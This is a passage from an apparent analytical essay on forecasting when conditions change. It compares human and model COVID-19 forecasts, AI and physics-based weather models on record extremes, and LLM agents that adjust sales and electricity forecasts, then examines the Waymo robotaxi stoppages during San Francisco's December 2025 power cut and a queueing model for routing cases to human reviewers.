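| UK, through the reproduction number, ordinary scale | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| UK, through the reproduction number, log scale | 0.93 | 1.98 |

For UK cases, whether people or the hub scored better depends on the scale used. The hub's forecasts tended to be lower than people's, which helped it on the ordinary scale, where errors around the July peak dominate the average. It hurt the hub on the log scale, which gives more weight to the weeks when cases rose faster than forecast. Most of the differences are small compared with the week-to-week variation in scores. The UK benchmark also included the human forecasts, which probably makes the two sets of forecasts look more alike than they were.

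The American results are closer to those of the first study. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) compared 46 models with 391 people from two forecasting websites in the first half of 2021. Individual people did slightly worse than individual models on average, but the combined human forecast was about as good as the combined model forecast. Combining human and model forecasts improved predictions of cases but did not clearly improve predictions of deaths. The study included only six forecasts of cases and six of deaths, made while the epidemic was mostly receding.

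### Whether a stable lag explains the difference

Bosse and colleagues proposed an explanation for the German and Polish result. Cases depend on policy, behaviour and testing, which people can read about. Deaths follow cases after a delay, and a model can estimate the delay and the fraction who die more precisely than a person can.

Two models in the same study support the second half of that claim. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the model that predicted deaths from past deaths alone had a relative score of 1.79. The other model, which calculated deaths from reported cases, scored 1.22, slightly better than the crowd. Three and four weeks ahead, many of the deaths would come from cases not yet reported, so the second model had to rely on predicted cases, and the crowd's forecasts were better.

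If models do well on deaths because deaths have a stable link to earlier cases, they should lose that advantage when the link changes. The link was changing in the UK that summer. Vaccination was reducing the share of cases that ended in death, the Delta variant was spreading, and infections had shifted towards younger people, partly because of the European football championship. This was real drift, since the same number of cases led to a different number of deaths. It could explain the apparent contradiction in the UK results, where people who forecast directly did better on deaths than on cases on the ordinary scale.

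The forecasts made through the reproduction number fit this reading. The model that converted them into cases and deaths estimated one fatality ratio from the last four weeks and held it constant. Participants could preview the cases their forecasts implied, but not the deaths. They forecast cases about as well this way as they did directly, but their error scores for deaths were about twice the benchmark's. As with the car-parts merchants, people supplied an input and a model calculated the rest, but here the fatality ratio used later in the calculation was out of date and participants couldn't change it.

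The explanation is plausible but unproven. Deaths rose steadily that summer, which made them fairly easy to predict, and 13 weeks is a short test. People also relied on the old link to some extent. After cases peaked in July, they and the models all expected deaths to fall, but deaths kept rising.

### Models that expect a peak

Turning points are hard for any forecaster to predict, and a model that continues the latest trend will be wrong whenever that trend reverses. When cases in Germany peaked in November 2020, every forecast in the study was too high. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* evaluates England's official projections and also found the largest errors around peaks and troughs.

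One remedy is to build in the reason why an epidemic must eventually slow down, which is that it runs out of people to infect. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, add this to any existing forecast by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1:

adjusted forecast = forecast × exp(−θ × total forecast up to that week)

The parameter θ controls the strength of the correction. The method uses the value that would have made past forecasts most accurate. If a model predicts 100, 120, 144 and 173 hospital admissions over the next four weeks, setting θ to 0.001 lowers these to about 90, 96, 100 and 101, so the curve flattens.

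The correction reduced the average error of three simple models by about 10% when they forecast American COVID-19 hospital admissions from 2020 to 2023, and by about 21% during the first Omicron wave. It improved the national hub's ensemble by 5% overall and by 10% before and during peaks.

The correction is weakest when the disease is new. In a simulated epidemic, θ stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, because the data up to then showed only growth. The correction can only lower a forecast, so it cannot help predict a new rise.

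Another remedy is to combine models that react at different speeds. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models on 190 weeks of COVID-19 cases in Ontario. ARIMA, a standard statistical method, projects a series from its recent values and forecast errors. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, which in effect predict from similar situations in the past.

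The researchers identified peaks and troughs, then refitted each model as they added one to four weeks of data from after the turn. ARIMA's error fell quickly with the new data, while the tree-based models adjusted more gradually. But ARIMA's error grew faster as the forecasts extended further ahead, up to six weeks. A model that follows the newest figures closely will respond to a turn early, but it will also respond to random variation.

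Zou and colleagues therefore averaged the three, with weights that depended on how far ahead they were forecasting and how many new weeks of data they had. The average had the lowest error at every forecast distance they plotted. Training on older data could also make forecasts worse. For a two-week forecast at the end of the period, ARIMA and XGBoost both did better when trained only on data since March 2022.

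These results come from a single province, and the researchers chose the turning points with hindsight. Even the quickest model needed some data from after a turning point.

### Knowing the news, or judging it better

In forecasts for Germany and Poland, human forecasters adapted fastest after the November 2020 peak, and the hub ensemble adapted slowest. The German government had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November, and stricter testing rules took effect on 11 November. Forecasters who knew this had reason to expect fewer reported cases, because the lockdown could reduce infections and the testing rules could reduce the share of infections detected. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have known, though most of them lived in the UK and may have missed some of the details.

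If the participants did know the news, that alone could explain their success. A fair test of judgment would give the same news to people and models, or withhold it from both. None of these studies did that, and participants could read whatever they liked and even consult models.

Comparing experts with other participants gives a rough idea of what expertise adds, since both groups could follow the same news. In the UK, self-described experts forecast cases somewhat better than the others did. Their forecasts of deaths were better on the ordinary scale but worse on the log scale. The groups were small, with a median of eight experts and about eleven others, so this is weak evidence either way.

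Familiarity with a disease may matter more. Bosse and colleagues cite work by Farrow and others in which people beat models at forecasting two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than the models on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then almost unknown in the Americas. This is evidence against the idea that human judgment works best when something is new.

The clearest evidence that news can improve models' forecasts comes from Australia. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, describe the weekly forecasts they gave the government. On 11 June 2022, the forecasts predicted falling cases in every state and territory, in line with the latest counts. On 16 June, the team received genetic data from New South Wales and used them to estimate how much faster a new variant, BA.5, was spreading than its predecessors.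 They added this estimate to their models, and the next forecasts predicted a rise in every state and territory, although total cases were not yet rising. Cases began to climb later in June and peaked in July.

The total number of cases can hide such a change. Suppose an old variant causes 9,000 cases a week, falling by 20% each week, while a new one causes 1,000, rising by 50% each week.

| Week | Old variant | New variant | Total |
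|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 7,200 | 1,500 | 8,700 |
| 2 | 5,760 | 2,250 | 8,010 |
| 3 | 4,608 | 3,375 | 7,983 |
| 4 | 3,686 | 5,063 | 8,749 |
| 5 | 2,949 | 7,594 | 10,543 |

The total falls for three weeks and then rises. A model given only the total will project a further fall, but anyone who knows the two growth rates can calculate in week 0 when the rise will begin. People still had to recognise that the genetic data mattered and decide how to use them. After that, the models could predict the rise without human adjustment.

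The same Australian team's forecasts had been much worse a few months earlier, when the first Omicron variant arrived. The variant was widely reported, but the models that simulated transmission did not allow for how far vaccine protection had dropped, how quickly testing was changing or how much the school holidays reduced contact. The forecasts put the peaks about two weeks too late. Relaxing the assumptions about immunity and testing did not correct the timing.

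## Physics models and language models as alternatives to the human observer

The theory of transmission behind Australia's Omicron forecasts still applied, even though some of the assumptions used with it were out of date. A model based on sound theory can sometimes forecast conditions that the records don't contain, as people did in the earlier cases, and record-breaking weather is a test of this ability. Software that reads the news can sometimes do the same, provided that someone has written down the information that the statistical model lacks. Language models that revise forecasts test how well this approach works.

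### Record heat, cold and wind

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate what happens next. Developers train a learned model to predict the next state from the current one, using decades of past weather data instead of these equations. The learned model produces a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, whereas a physics-based model needs a supercomputer. Most learned models still rely on physics-based ones for their training data and their starting estimate of current conditions.

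In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017, the years that supplied nearly all the training data. Anything more extreme in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell counts separately, so a single heatwave can account for many heat records.

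Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, a physics model. But HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. They also forecast too few records and tended to make errors on the same events, so a second learned model would be a poor check on the first.

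Record heat is virtual drift because the inputs have moved outside the range of the training data while the laws of physics have stayed the same. The equations in HRES therefore still hold. The factory's closure was real drift, and no comparable equation links a factory's closure to the number of bus passengers.

A local record may also be ordinary weather somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, possibly because its training data included similar weather from other regions.

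### Why learned forecasts stay close to past extremes

Zhang and colleagues think that learned models in effect interpolate between past weather patterns, which puts a soft cap on their forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to how developers train the models and how researchers compare them. Developers usually train the models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes.

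Suppose a town's July record is 39°C, and tomorrow has a 75% chance of reaching 36°C and a 25% chance of reaching 40°C. A model trained on squared error will forecast the average, 37°C, which is below the record, even if its probabilities are exactly right. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast 40°C in about a quarter of such cases.

Averaging explains why learned models miss records, but it doesn't explain their larger errors. If the temperature does reach 40°C, the average forecast is three degrees too low, a squared error of 9. A single run that reflected the true chances would be exactly right a quarter of the time and four degrees too low otherwise, for an average squared error of 12. An average should therefore have a smaller squared error than a single run even on record days, but the learned models had larger errors than HRES.

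HRES may have had smaller errors than the learned models on heat records partly because it forecasts too many of them. In 2022 it forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, and this tendency lowers its error when researchers count only real records. But it did not forecast too many cold or wind records, and it still generally had the smallest errors on those. It may also benefit from its finer resolution, and because its own system helps produce the data that researchers treat as the truth. Still, the learned models likely did worse in part because they are weaker outside their training range.

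### Misses against false alarms

Zhang later joined a second comparison that used the weather of 2022 and included a newer learned model, Aurora. The table shows the rates for heat records from *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), converted to counts per 100 records that occurred. The forecasts were made one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
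|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for anyone who loses more than about three times as much from a missed record as from a false alarm. A city that opens cooling centres in a heatwave may well be in that position.

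The choice of score can reverse the ranking. HRES generally had the smallest error on days when a record occurred, but this measure ignores false alarms. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. On that score, Aurora was generally best, and HRES was worse than all three learned models at longer range. The models differed mainly in how readily they forecast extremes, and little in how much information their forecasts contained about them.

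If so, a weather service could make better use of a learned model by issuing warnings even when its forecast falls short of the record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this idea. After a statistical correction to each model's forecasts, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. But the correction used the outcomes of the same forecasts, so the result shows what GraphCast might achieve. Zhang and colleagues had also tried different warning thresholds, and HRES still did better.

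### Newer models have closed part of the gap

Newer learned weather models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, instead of one average. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, their Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. Even 12 hours ahead, every physics-based run was too cool for London on 19 July 2022.

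These results treat gridded estimates of the weather as the truth. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models' advantage three days ahead fell to 10% and 7%, and about half of the records were hotter than anything in their ensembles. The results were mixed against a different set of gridded estimates.

A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the share of records it missed to between 9% and 16%. The corrected ensemble then forecast too many records, and its Brier scores were still worse than those of the learned models. Still, much of the ensemble's error was consistent, so past data could help correct it. Forecasters can therefore combine physics and learning, using equations to predict weather outside the range of past observations and learning from past errors to adjust the forecast.

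Zhang and colleagues expected ensembles of learned forecasts to perform poorly too, because developers train them on the same historical data. The heat results are evidence against that, but they cover only one year and one variable. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing these models itself.

The results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN underestimated the storms' strongest winds, whereas ECMWF's ensemble was within 10% on average. Someone planning an evacuation would therefore want FGN's forecast of the storm's track and ECMWF's forecast of its winds.

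None of these studies measures what human meteorologists add. Wessel and colleagues point out that weather services correct the raw model output, blend several models and apply their forecasters' judgment before issuing a forecast, and they recommend testing the whole process. A fair test of the forecasters would need the guidance they saw and the forecast they issued each day, including days when they expected a record that did not occur.

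### An agent that edits the forecast

No set of equations can replace the outside information that planners use to forecast ticket sales or electricity prices, but much of it exists as text. A language model can read this text and revise a numerical forecast, as planners do by hand.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built such an agent at Trip.com, a travel company. TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, first produces a baseline from past sales. The system puts the dates, actual sales, baseline and revised forecast in a table, where the agent may change only the revised forecast. The agent looks up holidays, sales in the same period of earlier years, and notes on its past revisions. It can then multiply the forecast for a range of dates or replace individual values, and it must record its evidence and confidence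 for each change. When the forecast covers a long period, a separate agent examines each event. Once the real sales arrive, the system compares them with both forecasts and saves a note for future revisions.

Two details address problems that retailers have with human planners. The agent is instructed to make no change if the baseline already reflects an event, to avoid counting it twice. The log preserves every revision and the reason for it.

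The researchers tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. In forecasts made two weeks before the nine-day Spring Festival holiday of 2026, TimesFM alone had an average error of 263% during the holiday because it forecast sales at their normal level. Prophet, a forecasting program that includes holiday effects, had an average error of 156%, and the agent had one of 33%. The table gives average errors from a longer test, in which each system forecast 126 days at once. The units are arbitrary because the company rescaled its sales figures. The last row was calculated from the published averages.

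| Period | TimesFM alone | Prophet | TimesFM with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year, 3 days | 304 | 241 | 28 |
| Spring Festival, 9 days | 743 | 509 | 89 |
| Qingming, 3 days | 324 | 199 | 169 |
| Labour Day, 5 days | 516 | 188 | 59 |
| The other 106 days | 204 | 153 | 205 |

The agent greatly improved the forecasts for holidays and left those for other days about the same. Prophet was more accurate than the agent on the other days, so their average errors over the whole period were about equal.

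Every event in these tests was a recurring holiday, and the agent mainly looked up what happened the year before. For the Spring Festival, it copied the previous year's sales day by day, which a short program could also do. The tests included no human planners and no unprecedented event.

A smaller test more closely resembled an unexpected change. Over three ordinary weeks in January, sales rose increasingly above the baseline, from 2.5% in the first week to 18% in the second. With notes on those errors, the agent's error in the third week was 5.2%, compared with 8.0% without them, though the notes had slightly increased its error in the second week. The agent adapts this way only after errors occur, so it has the same kind of delay as a monitoring rule.

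### JudgeCast and its three kinds of failure

A forecast error doesn't show which piece of information the forecaster misjudged. If a shop sells more than expected during a promotion on a rainy day, the planner may have underestimated the effect of the promotion or overestimated the effect of the rain. *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes a system designed to learn from such errors anyway.

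A forecasting model called Chronos-2 makes a base forecast from the past values of the series alone. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then gives each of the other inputs, such as a forecast of wind power, one of five labels, from a strong downward effect to a strong upward one. After labelling the inputs, it chooses a number to add to the base forecast or subtract from it. When the outcome is known, the language model proposes four other sets of labels that might explain the error. The system works out the adjustment that each set, including the original, would have produced. It stores the best set only if its adjustment would have improved on the base forecast. Later forecasts draw on the most similar stored cases.

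JudgeCast's squared error was on average 16.7% lower than that of the best competing method across five electricity markets, one series of electricity demand and one set of shop sales. Its corrected memory reduced squared error by 12.1% on average compared with having no memory, whereas storing the original judgments helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

In that comparison, Chronos-2 received none of the extra inputs. When Kwon and colleagues supplied them directly, Chronos-2 did better than JudgeCast in both markets where they report this result. For Nordic electricity prices, Chronos-2's squared error was 25.1 without the inputs and 15.9 with them, while JudgeCast's was 19.7. When they shifted one input by 12 hours so that it no longer matched the prices, Chronos-2's error rose to 25.0 but JudgeCast's rose only to 21.5, and the language model more often labelled the faulty input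 as having no effect. The language model was therefore most useful when an input had become unreliable, which can also happen when the world changes.

Kwon and colleagues describe three kinds of failure in forecasts for an American electricity market:

- **Wrong direction.** JudgeCast raises a forecast that it should have lowered, or the reverse. This happened more often when the inputs were only slightly unusual and similar past cases disagreed.
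- **Unnecessary adjustment.** The base forecast is already close to the outcome, and the change makes it worse. This is a false alarm.
- **Missed reversal.** The base forecast is too low for part of the day and too high for the rest, but JudgeCast adjusts it in much the same direction throughout.

In all three, the memory either supported the mistake or gave no clear warning of it. A planner with the same information might have done no better. But a system that learns how to adjust from similar past cases will be least reliable when conditions no longer resemble those cases.

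### When the model may already know the outcome

Most of JudgeCast's test data end between 2015 and 2019, years before GPT-5 mini existed. A language model tested on old events may have been trained on text that reports their outcomes, or may find them through a search tool. *Programming Prescience* (2026) describes this problem, temporal leakage, as one reason users struggle to trust tests of AI forecasters.

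Even a little leakage can inflate a system's score. A system that would get 70% of questions right by reasoning will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% if it has memorized the answers to one question in five. The problem is likely to be worst for unprecedented events, because people write a lot about them afterwards. JudgeCast also reduced squared error by about 7% on British COVID-19 figures, but GPT-5 mini's training text presumably includes accounts of how the epidemic went. Hourly electricity prices are a safer test, since few people write about them. Other methods that used GPT-5 mini to forecast these prices directly usually did worse than Chronos-2, so recall alone probably doesn't explain JudgeCast's success.

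Careful design can limit leakage. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) found that scores in a controlled test on past questions were consistent with scores in a live contest in May 2026, though the comparison covers only one weekly round. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) argues that only events that haven't happened yet rule out leakage completely. In its test, six language models forecast the 2026 football World Cup while it was under way. They did much better on questions about the tournament as a whole than on single matches.

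### AI systems against expert human forecasters

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, outscored AI systems in live contests in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the difference in one quarter was not statistically significant.

The gap has since narrowed or disappeared. ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) on events whose outcomes are not yet known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, once expected the two to draw level in November 2026 (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*). In July 2026 it announced that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The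 best system came from the company Cassi AI.

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that steadily improving systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

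ForecastBench also takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that, by 11 August 2026, 442 entrants had done worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A high rank on these questions may therefore reflect little more than staying close to the market price.

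People and machines answered the same questions at the same time in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest lasting about four months. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the system. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, but the result is still stronger evidence than ForecastBench's comparison with old human forecasts. Together, the two comparisons make it hard to argue that people are generally better at forecasting events a few months away.

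AI systems may still be weaker on conditional questions, such as how a vaccine requirement would change the number of deaths. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found this in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still think the systems trail top superforecasters on such questions. Anyone deciding how to respond to a new situation has to answer such questions.

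Forecasting contests also begin after someone has noticed a development. One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would infect at least five people who had not been passengers. Someone had to recognise and report the outbreak before anyone could write that question. The contests therefore measure how well people and machines interpret a known development, not who would have noticed it first.

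### What an agent with the same documents still lacks

An agent that reads what an expert reads removes much of the advantage that people had over purely numerical models. In 2020, for example, such an agent could have learned the end date of the French lockdown from the government's announcement, as planners did. It can also read far more than a person can. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's agent interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take the writer a week. An expert's better access to the news is therefore a weak reason to keep a person in the job.

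Some people have information that no document contains, such as what manufacturers tell the car-parts merchants or what a caller tells a hotline worker. Organisations can write some of this down, and an agent that received notes of the merchants' calls might use them as well as the merchants do. But somebody must first think to ask for the information, and the person asked must be willing to share it. The Hindustan Times article likewise predicts that people will keep the ability to collect information in the real world, even as machines get better at combining it.

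The value of human experience is harder to assess. Telling the Future gives less weight than it once did to the concern that language models would suffer from lacking the tacit knowledge people gain by living, because an agent can check how often similar things have happened instead of relying on a feel for them. That works well for elections and papal visits. The argument is weakest after an unprecedented change, when there may be no similar events to count. However, human experience may not help then either, as forecasters found when they struggled with an unfamiliar mosquito-borne disease.

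For the bus company, an agent could read the local paper each morning and lower the forecast on the day the paper reports that the factory will close. It could do this for every line in the network, though nobody has measured how many irrelevant stories would also lead it to change a forecast. A driver might hear about the closure a week earlier from workers on the bus, but the agent will receive the news that early only if the driver tells someone who records it.

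## Robotaxis in a city-wide power cut: many cases needing help at once

A language model can revise the forecast for every bus line in a network within minutes, but a person can deal with only one case at a time. That limit matters most when a change affects many cases at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, for example, hundreds of driverless taxis depended on the same small remote staff.

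Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. That Saturday, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at the dark junctions and stayed there, blocking buses, an ambulance and fire engines.

### What a car did at a dark traffic light

Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns to cross. But sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

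The assistants advise the cars but do not drive them. In a letter released by Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), Waymo explains that an assistant answers a question or suggests a path, which the car's software may reject, and then takes the next request from any car. Answers usually take seconds, and the software resolves most questions before an answer arrives, so a slow answer normally does little harm. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, that cars unsure about a junction with dark traffic lights wait until an assistant responds.

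Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months after the power cut, reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo writes in its letter that it plans staffing from expected mileage and from records of past requests, sorted by city and time of day. None of these inputs reveals a power cut, so the staffing plan had the same weakness as the bus company's forecast after the factory closed.

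### Five hours between the first dark light and the surge

The times below come from Waymo's filing to the regulator, the city transport agency's filing (SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026), and the mayor's text messages, as described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
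|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights were dark, but Waymo's cars were crossing without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities were losing power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it was still serving the city |
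| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose well above normal |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff asked Waymo to move a car blocking an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city received more reports of driverless-car incidents than at any other time that day |
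| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive told the mayor that all the reported locations were clear |

Waymo noticed the power cut early but was late to realise that so many dark traffic lights could overwhelm the assistants. The filing does not explain why requests surged at about 5 p.m., but night was falling by then, which may have made the junctions harder to judge.

There had also been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June. During another city emergency, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

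On the day of the power cut, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest, about 60 cars. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that its cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many because its staff had more urgent work.

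Waymo at first claimed that its figures on stopped cars were confidential, and the city still has no record of where the cars stopped or for how long. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the company's explanation, which is that requests for help became backlogged. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stoppages to a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from their base. The backlog is more likely to be the main cause, because Waymo designs its cars to find a place to pull over if they lose the connection, and a company looking for an excuse would have preferred to blame the phone network.

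Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This is largely right, since treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop was still correct. The number of cars that needed an answer at once was new.

### How a shared shock overwhelms the operators

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally makes 100 requests for help an hour, and five operators can each handle 30, or 150 in total. If cars run into difficulty independently, the hourly number of requests has a standard deviation of about 10. An hour with 150 requests would be five standard deviations above the average and would almost never occur.

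Then the power fails, and every car makes two requests an hour. Now 2,000 requests an hour arrive against a capacity of 150, and the backlog at first grows by 1,850 an hour. It can't keep growing that fast if each car waits for an answer, because a waiting car makes no new requests. After t hours, the number of cars waiting is

925 × (1 − e^(−2t))

which gives 364 after a quarter of an hour, 585 after half an hour and 800 after an hour. The number levels off at 925. The other 75 cars keep moving and make 150 requests an hour, exactly what the operators can handle. A car that joins the queue at that point waits about six hours.

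Doubling the staff to ten would still leave 850 cars waiting. Real jams can be worse because stopped cars block each other, as law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed in the pictures of robotaxis from San Francisco. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

The people who might have cleared the cars away were busy too. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

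A larger fleet needs proportionately less spare capacity to absorb ordinary variation. With ten times as many cars, the average would be 1,000 requests an hour and the standard deviation only about 32. But a power cut would still produce ten times as many requests. Growth therefore encourages a company to cut the spare capacity it would need when many cars require help at once. San Francisco's agencies asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and this arithmetic supports their request.

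### A model of drift and congestion

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) set out mathematically how a company should divide work between an unreliable model and a limited number of experts. Cases arrive at random, each with a risk score s between 0 and 1 that reflects how uncertain the model is. The company either lets the model decide or sends the case to a queue for the experts.

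Two things describe the state of the system at any moment. One is q, the number of cases with the experts or waiting for them. The other is θ, the model's reliability, which switches at random between a normal regime and one or more worse ones. There are three costs:

- **Automation.** Letting the model decide has an expected cost c(s, θ), which rises with the risk score and is higher when reliability is worse.
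- **Review.** Each case sent to an expert costs a fixed fee, f.
- **Delay.** The company pays for every minute that cases wait, and the cost grows with the queue.

The best policy is to send a case to an expert when

c(s, θ) ≥ f + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

Here V is the total future cost from a given state, so the bracket is the extra cost of adding one case to the queue, including the delay to everyone behind it. Wang and Rachev call this the shadow price of capacity.

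It follows that a case should go to a person when its risk score is above a threshold, and that this threshold should rise as the queue grows. Under a further assumption, the threshold should fall when the model becomes less reliable. In the simulation, automating a case with risk score s costs 50s² in the normal regime and 100s² in the bad one, and the fee for sending it to a person is 2. If adding a case to the queue doesn't raise future costs, the threshold is 0.20 in the normal regime and 0.14 in the bad one. If it raises them by 16 (an invented figure), the thresholds become 0.60 and 0.42.

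Wang and Rachev also assume that drift raises the cost of the model's errors by more than it raises the shadow price. A shared shock can make this false. If the extra cost of a longer queue jumped from 16 to 48 in the bad regime, the threshold there would be 0.71, higher than the normal 0.60. The company should then require a higher risk before sending a case to a person, even though the model has become worse. Wang and Rachev consider their assumption typical where a missed error does far more harm than a delay, but in San Francisco the delay itself did much of the harm.

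They also prove that any policy must either accept unsafe decisions or let the queue grow without end if, on long-run average, the cases too risky to automate in each regime arrive faster than the experts can handle them. This test is useful for planning but can miss a rare emergency. If the power fails for six hours once a year, the invented fleet's average rises only from 100 requests an hour to about 101, well within the capacity of 150, even though most of the cars would be standing still that evening.

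The simulation covers a content-moderation team that receives ten posts a minute and has five reviewers. At the stated rates, the reviewers could together check six posts a minute (the paper gives 7.5).

| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

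Adjusting to the queue accounts for about 97% of the saving. Knowing about the drift reduced the cost by only another 4% or so, but nearly halved the rate of severe errors. The simulated drift is also familiar. It begins every 20 minutes on average and lasts five, and the company always knows which regime it is in and what errors cost there. After a novel change, someone would first have to work out both of these things.

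Wang and Rachev estimate that it takes anywhere from hours to weeks to install a repaired model after detecting drift. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended service less than an hour after the surge in requests and resumed most of it the next day. Engineers could not have collected examples, retrained the software and tested it in that time. A company can change a threshold or an instruction to its cars much faster.

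### When people's effort depends on the AI

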